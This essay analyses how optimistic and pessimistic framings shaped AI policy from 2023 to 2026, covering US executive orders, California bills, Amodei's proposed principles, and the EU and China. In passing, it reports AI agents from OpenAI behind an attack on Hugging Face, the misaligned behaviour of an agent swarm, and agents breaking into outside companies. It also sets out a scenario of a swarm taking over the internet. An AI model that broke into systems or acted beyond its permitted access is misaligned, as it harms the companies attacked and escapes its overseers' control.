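Some people also benefit from optimism about AI. Morris (2026) observes in *VET*, a framework for sorting claims about AI, that the most enthusiastic predictions often come from the heads of AI start-ups and the venture capitalists who fund them. One of her examples is Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies that could lose value under stricter regulation. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues suggests that optimistic stories can also help sell products. After reading that AI saves energy in buildings, people became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, even though a chatbot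 does not provide those savings.

Morris cites hopeful essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as examples of hype, but both men also signed the statement about extinction. If self-interest can explain their hope and their fear equally well, it doesn't help us tell which is justified.

A claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but house fires are a real danger. Nor are critics wrong just because they have interests of their own. AlgorithmWatch works on present harms and might gain if funders cared more about those, but its point about the council and the bypass would be just as good if Andreessen had made it.

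Self-interest does affect how much we should learn from somebody's word alone. Suppose we think a danger is 50% likely to be real. A disinterested expert would warn us 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. After her warning, the probability rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

An executive who profits from warnings might give one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. His warning raises the probability only to

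(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

We have learned almost nothing from him, but that doesn't mean he is wrong. The same reasoning applies to an investor who promises that AI will be safe. In both cases, it makes sense to ignore who is speaking and examine the argument.

### What would show that a framing caused a policy

To show that a framing caused a policy, researchers have to compare what officials did with what they would have done if they hadn't encountered the framing. The most direct way is to choose at random who encounters it.

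Researchers could send each of the roughly 7,400 American state legislators one accurate briefing, on catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms, its benefits, or an unrelated subject such as road repairs. They would then record which bills each member sponsored over the next two years, how they voted, and what they wanted to fund. Actions like these are better evidence of priorities than ratings, because time and money are limited. If warnings of catastrophe distract officials, the members who received them should do less about present harms than those who read about road repairs.

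Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose that 10% of members would normally sponsor a bill on AI's present harms, and that a briefing on catastrophe cut this to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 1,350 members in each group, or 5,400 altogether. A national parliament is too small. Members also talk to one another, so a framing could spread between groups and make its effect harder to detect. And one briefing is slight exposure compared with years of lobbying, so finding no effect would not be conclusive.

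Researchers could also study fellowship programmes that get more requests than they can fill, comparing the offices that just got a fellow with those that just missed out. This would be much more informative than the case of Senator Heinrich. An office that asks for help with AI is probably interested in AI already, and comparing it with other offices that also asked removes much of the difference in prior interest.

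Researchers can't randomise a single law, so they have to trace how it came about. They would need successive drafts, minutes of meetings and interviews with the officials involved, which Oldenburg and Papyshev also recommend. The strongest evidence would be that officials dropped an option they had been seriously considering soon after they took up a new framing, and that the reasons they gave at the time drew on that framing. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, such as an election or the release of ChatGPT.

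Bakiner's 302 submissions would be a good place to start. Some of them probably made similar proposals for different reasons, such as human rights or the safety of advanced AI. Researchers could check which of these proposals got into the final law. If proposals from equally powerful organisations did better with one justification than with another, the framing itself probably made a difference.

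## Optimism and pessimism in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Even without a study of that kind, the order of events can rule out some explanations. If a new president reverses a policy while the technology stays much the same, his outlook or his supporters' interests probably mattered. If the same politician changes course soon after an accident, the accident probably influenced the decision. These causes can also combine, because an accident that frightens voters gives an ambitious politician a selfish reason to act.

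### 2023 and 2024: warnings and a veto

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no laboratory stopped.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest new AI models to give the government their safety test results. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

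Researchers had been issuing such warnings for more than a decade with little effect on policy. AI had not yet caused a disaster, but ministers could now talk to ChatGPT themselves. Seeing what it could do, rather than an accident, seems to have moved governments.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

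In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to have outside safety audits and a way to shut their models down, and made their liability for harm clearer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He sided with technology companies that called its requirements too rigid, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). The state partly shared the companies' interests, since 32 of the top 50 AI companies are in California. But Newsom also gave a reason unrelated to their profits, that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security.

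### 2025: a new president and a race with China

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

Events don't explain this reversal. No discovery had shown that AI was safer than people had thought at Bletchley. DeepSeek's cheap and impressive R1 model made talk of a race with China more persuasive, but the Chinese company released it on the day Trump revoked the order, and Republicans had already promised the revocation in their 2024 platform. The remaining explanations are outlook and interests, which are hard to separate here because investors such as Marc Andreessen had backed Trump and shared his views on regulation.

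In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which treated winning the AI race as a matter of national security and economic survival, as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes. But it also recommended that the government test the most capable models for national security risks.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. These approvals are the best evidence from the period that interests could override a stated outlook, because we would expect a government driven by fear of China to keep its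 best technology from China.

Republicans also tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei called the proposal "far too blunt an instrument" because it would have left the country with neither state laws nor a national policy (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, voted to drop the ban once he could see that it would fail.

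In December Trump tried again with an executive order. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and other agencies to consider withholding money from states that had them. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, responded that an executive order "can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

California had meanwhile passed a milder law than the one Newsom vetoed. Senate Bill 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against it, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, while Anthropic supported it. Andreessen Horowitz thought the greatest danger was the precedent for other states, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google,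 OpenAI* (2025). Preferring federal rules is reasonable, but Congress hadn't passed any, so without state laws there would have been no rules for the time being.

### Executive Order 14409 and the June export controls

The administration's stated policy had not changed by early 2026. In February its delegation rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In March the White House opposed creating any new federal body to make rules for AI.

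Then Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding flaws in software, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In the first section, he credits American innovation to the government's refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". In the third, he asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, so that intelligence and cybersecurity officials can review them. He adds that this section does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, quotes these passages in an essay for the Internet Governance Project (2026) and calls the order "schizophrenic".

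Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls restricted foreign nationals' access even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Trump's outlook had hardly changed, so Mythos is the best explanation for the order. But outlook still affected which measures the government chose. A government that mainly fears a rival will start by restricting foreigners, whereas one that mainly feared losing control of AI would have looked at how Anthropic trained the models, because a misaligned system is dangerous regardless of its user's nationality.

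Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and make testing compulsory. Other critics objected to the secrecy. The government would test models against classified benchmarks, with no written standards and no appeal, and companies that relied on federal goodwill could hardly refuse to take part. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation asked Trump on 9 September to publish the review framework.

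By July the administration was reportedly considering an independent AI watchdog modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Four months earlier, the administration had opposed a new rule-making body.

### Mueller's two narratives

Mueller traces these contradictions to two stories that he thinks have driven AI policy for four years. In one, AI might escape human control and destroy us, so governments should work together to slow its development. In the other, the United States is racing China, so it should speed up development on its own and treat safety rules as obstacles.

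He complains that many leading figures want to believe both. The administration wavers between the two. Anthropic wants international help in slowing AI down, but it also wants to keep advanced chips from China, whose help it would need.

The two stories recommend opposite speeds, but people can combine parts of them without contradicting themselves. Amodei argues that stricter export controls would preserve the American lead and so let American companies develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Rivals can also cooperate against one danger while competing over everything else. The United States, for example, kept restricting technology exports to the Soviet Union after the two countries signed the 1963 test ban treaty.

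Mueller's practical point is harder to answer. Unless Chinese officials also fear the technology, they have little reason to accept limits proposed by a country that is trying to hold their industry back.

Mueller prefers a third story, in which AI is one part of a worldwide digital economy and develops under market pressure. He calls it less ideological because it relies on reports of what companies and customers do. Such reports are a useful check on predictions of sudden mass unemployment. But the story also reflects an outlook, since Mueller sees signs that open competition benefits all societies. And sales of today's products don't show whether people could control a superintelligence.

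### From the July letters to the September accord

On 24 July, amid talk of a ban, Huang published an open letter against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem. More than 100 companies signed the letter, including Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic.

Two days later came "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by 1,324 employees of AI companies. They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development, so that the tools would exist before anyone had to decide when to use them. Unlike the 2023 letter, "Pacing the Frontier" didn't ask anyone to stop training.

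OpenAI had admitted five days earlier that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. That probably helped the letter get attention, though its organisers must have started collecting signatures before then, given how many there were.

Amodei cited two recent events as reasons for his September essay. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the misaligned behavior of OpenAI's swarm. He thought that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He also wanted democracies to try to bring authoritarian governments into the effort, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that they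 complied.

He also promised that companies wouldn't lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. The details deserve a close look, because a leading company loses little from a slowdown that also holds back its rivals.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing but said pacing didn't mean stopping, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. He thought AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company gained too much power.

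Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it but thinks one company breaking its promises would be enough to put the public at risk.

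Nobody had to change their mind to agree to the accord. Trump had imposed no regulation, and the companies that wanted outside scrutiny had a document that supported it.

### The case against pacing

Trump's main objection is that a slowdown would endanger the American lead over China. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he also called appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Even people who fear AI should answer the argument about China, because a slowdown that handed the lead to a less careful developer could increase the danger. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that a modest slowdown wouldn't hand over the lead but a severe one might, so Trump's objection is stronger against proposals for a severe slowdown.

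Huang thinks openness makes AI safer. In Paris in June 2025, he accused Amodei of believing AI is so frightening that only a few companies should build it, and said responsible development happens in the open. His argument is persuasive for ordinary software faults, which thousands of outsiders can help find, but less so for dangerous models, because nobody can recall them after release. Huang also has a commercial interest in openness, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train models.

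Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". In an earlier essay he called a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk of all. He also compared some supporters of regulation, executives who want rules that keep out competitors, to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while Baptists campaigned for it on principle.

He is right that delay can kill people, but how many depends on what the government delays. A ban on training would delay medical discoveries along with everything else. A rule that keeps a new model out of AI research for two months would still let biologists use it on the first day, so most of the harm would come later, because the models that follow would improve more slowly.

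Libertarian writers such as Thierer worry more about who has to ask permission, and the June export controls illustrate their concern. Officials acted immediately, without published criteria, and customers worldwide lost two products for 18 days. A confidential review process strengthens this objection, but a law with published tests and a right of appeal would meet much of it.

### Voters and money

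Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI even before the incidents of that summer. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* (Sanders, 2026) cites a Fox News poll in which 66% of registered voters were concerned about AI. It also cites a Pew survey in which only one American in ten felt a great deal of control over whether AI is used in their life, and more than six in ten wanted more control.

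The Hugging Face attack can't have caused opinions that people already held, but it may have given politicians an occasion to act on them. None of these questions was about pacing or extinction, so someone who thinks the government has done "too little" may be worried about children's chatbots.

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined two subjects, which weakens the result as evidence of a mandate for AI safety. A voter who was angry about a nearby data center could have said yes without being concerned about AI safety.

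Both camps spent money on the campaign. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes strict AI regulation, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among its first backers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also donated individually.

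Going by those two announcements, the opponents of regulation had at least five times as much money, though the announced sums aren't either side's total. Leading the Future also supports candidates in both parties, so the Democrats' victory doesn't show that it wasted its money. Brockman's case shows how badly labels can fit, since he was calling for limits on superintelligence fifteen months after Leading the Future's launch.

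### States and Congress

The industry's campaign against federal rules may have produced stricter state ones. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that the longer Congress did nothing, the more room states had to raise the standard a federal law would have to meet. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, the Illinois House unanimously passed a bill that goes beyond California's law by requiring outside audits. OpenAI, which had lobbied against California's law the year before, endorsed the Illinois bill.

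Newsom's change of mind fits the timing of the incidents better. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require outside evaluators and a "kill switch", both of which had been in the bill he vetoed. Between the veto and the order, AI agents had broken into outside companies, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate, and public alarm gave him an issue, but much of that alarm came from the incidents.

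His advisers published their recommendations in November. Wiblin supports them, and in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* he calls them much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose.

- The state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed independent evaluators would check that companies met them.
- Companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody. The deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two.
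- Officials could order a model's immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.
- Companies would disclose every quarter how they divide their computing power. The state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research.

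The cap works only if companies can't get around its definition of automated research. If a company called its automated research "product testing", the reported share would fall while the work went on.

Timing is another problem, because a law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted bills and wanted them passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators were due back on 7 December.

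His successor, Xavier Becerra, had been more cautious. In September, when he led the race by 22 points, his campaign didn't say whether he would carry out the recommendations. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026) reports that his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, called the kill switch "a gimmick" and feared that panic would lead to "really bad regulation". After winning, Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the plan starting in January. He named the standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown power, but not the cap on automated research.

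Changes to one bill in Congress show how far the argument had moved. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months and faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act in July.

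In November Trahan rewrote the act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also added disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of the month. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Hashim thinks the revised bill might still have a chance and argues that safety advocates who have given up on legislation are making a mistake.

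Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override in January, they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Rivalry among Democrats may also slow them down. Some of their incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

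The two parties can agree most easily on chip exports, because both of Mueller's stories support tighter limits. In November, a scandal broke over Huang's ties to a former executive of a company suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The leaders of both parties in the House then backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

### Limits on speed and limits on ability

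On 30 November, with Democrats about to take over Congress, Amodei proposed five principles for federal law.

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training or internally using a new frontier model, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Banks already work with supervisors like this.
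4. A model with much greater abilities could not help to improve future models until 60 to 90 days had passed, and an authority could extend the wait.
5. The law would tie the pace of development to progress in safety.

He suggested two ways to do the last of these, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency report. The government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, or it could block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer instead of only slowing them down. California's advisers chose something closer to the first. Officials can measure computing power more easily than safety, but a company at its cap gains nothing by making its models safer.

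Suppose a company needs 90 days to build a better model with the help of its last one. With no waiting period, it builds about four models a year. A 90-day wait cuts that to two, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait to only three and a half. Both effects would be smaller in practice because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that meet the new requirements would still be liable for damage.

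The proposal is much stronger than the transparency rules Amodei supported in 2025, but his outlook need not have changed as much, because what people ask for also depends on what they think they can get. In June, he said that safety advocates had asked for modest measures because it had once been hard to interest policymakers in anything but a hands-off approach. The Democratic victories had made safety legislation more likely, as The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* points out, so November was a good time to ask for more.

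A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes these limits as flexible.

A limit on how far AI can get ahead of people is a different kind of rule from a waiting period. A speed limit that halves the rate of progress only doubles the time AI takes to reach any given level of ability. A limit relative to people could hold AI at some level until people were able to understand and supervise more. It would be much harder to define, because AI's abilities are uneven. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at long division, and nobody wants to ban it. A regulator would have to decide which abilities count and how large a lead to allow in them.

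Both companies had commercial reasons to look responsible, but a law on these lines could also forbid them to release their most valuable products.

### The European Union and China

The EU began by regulating particular uses of AI rather than acting on a view about where the technology was heading. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Lawmakers later added duties for powerful general-purpose models, once it was clear that one model could serve thousands of uses, including some nobody had listed.

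Optimism and competition have influenced EU policy too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses of AI after companies complained that the technical standards weren't ready. The postponement became law in July 2026.

China's leaders expect AI to strengthen the economy, but they also restrict it. Since 2023, developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the chatbots' output must reflect "core socialist values". In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A government can therefore have high hopes for a technology and still regulate it heavily, if its main fear is what citizens might say with it. In September 2026, China and the United States also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each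 other.

The table compares these positions with MIRI's. Its last column is a judgment about which danger each side's proposals do least to reduce.

| | Outlook | First priority | Preferred instrument | Neglected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Great benefits, if America leads | Staying ahead of China | Light rules, export controls, voluntary promises | Losing control of American systems |
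| Andreessen and Huang | Great benefits, if developers are free | Fast and open development | Markets and open models | Harm that nobody can undo |
| Amodei and Altman | Great benefits, but grave harm if progress is too fast | Time for safety work | Tests, embedded evaluators, limits on speed or ability | The power of the few companies left in front |
| MIRI | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Preventing that | An international halt | Deaths that AI could have prevented |
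| Newsom's advisers | Grave harm, unless the state can step in | Control in an emergency | Licensed evaluators and shutdown orders | Dangerous development outside the state's reach |
| European Union | Depends on the use | Safety and rights in everyday life | Duties graded by risk | Benefits lost to delay and paperwork |
| China | Great benefits under state direction | Growth and political control | State plans, registration, censorship | Abuse of AI by the state |
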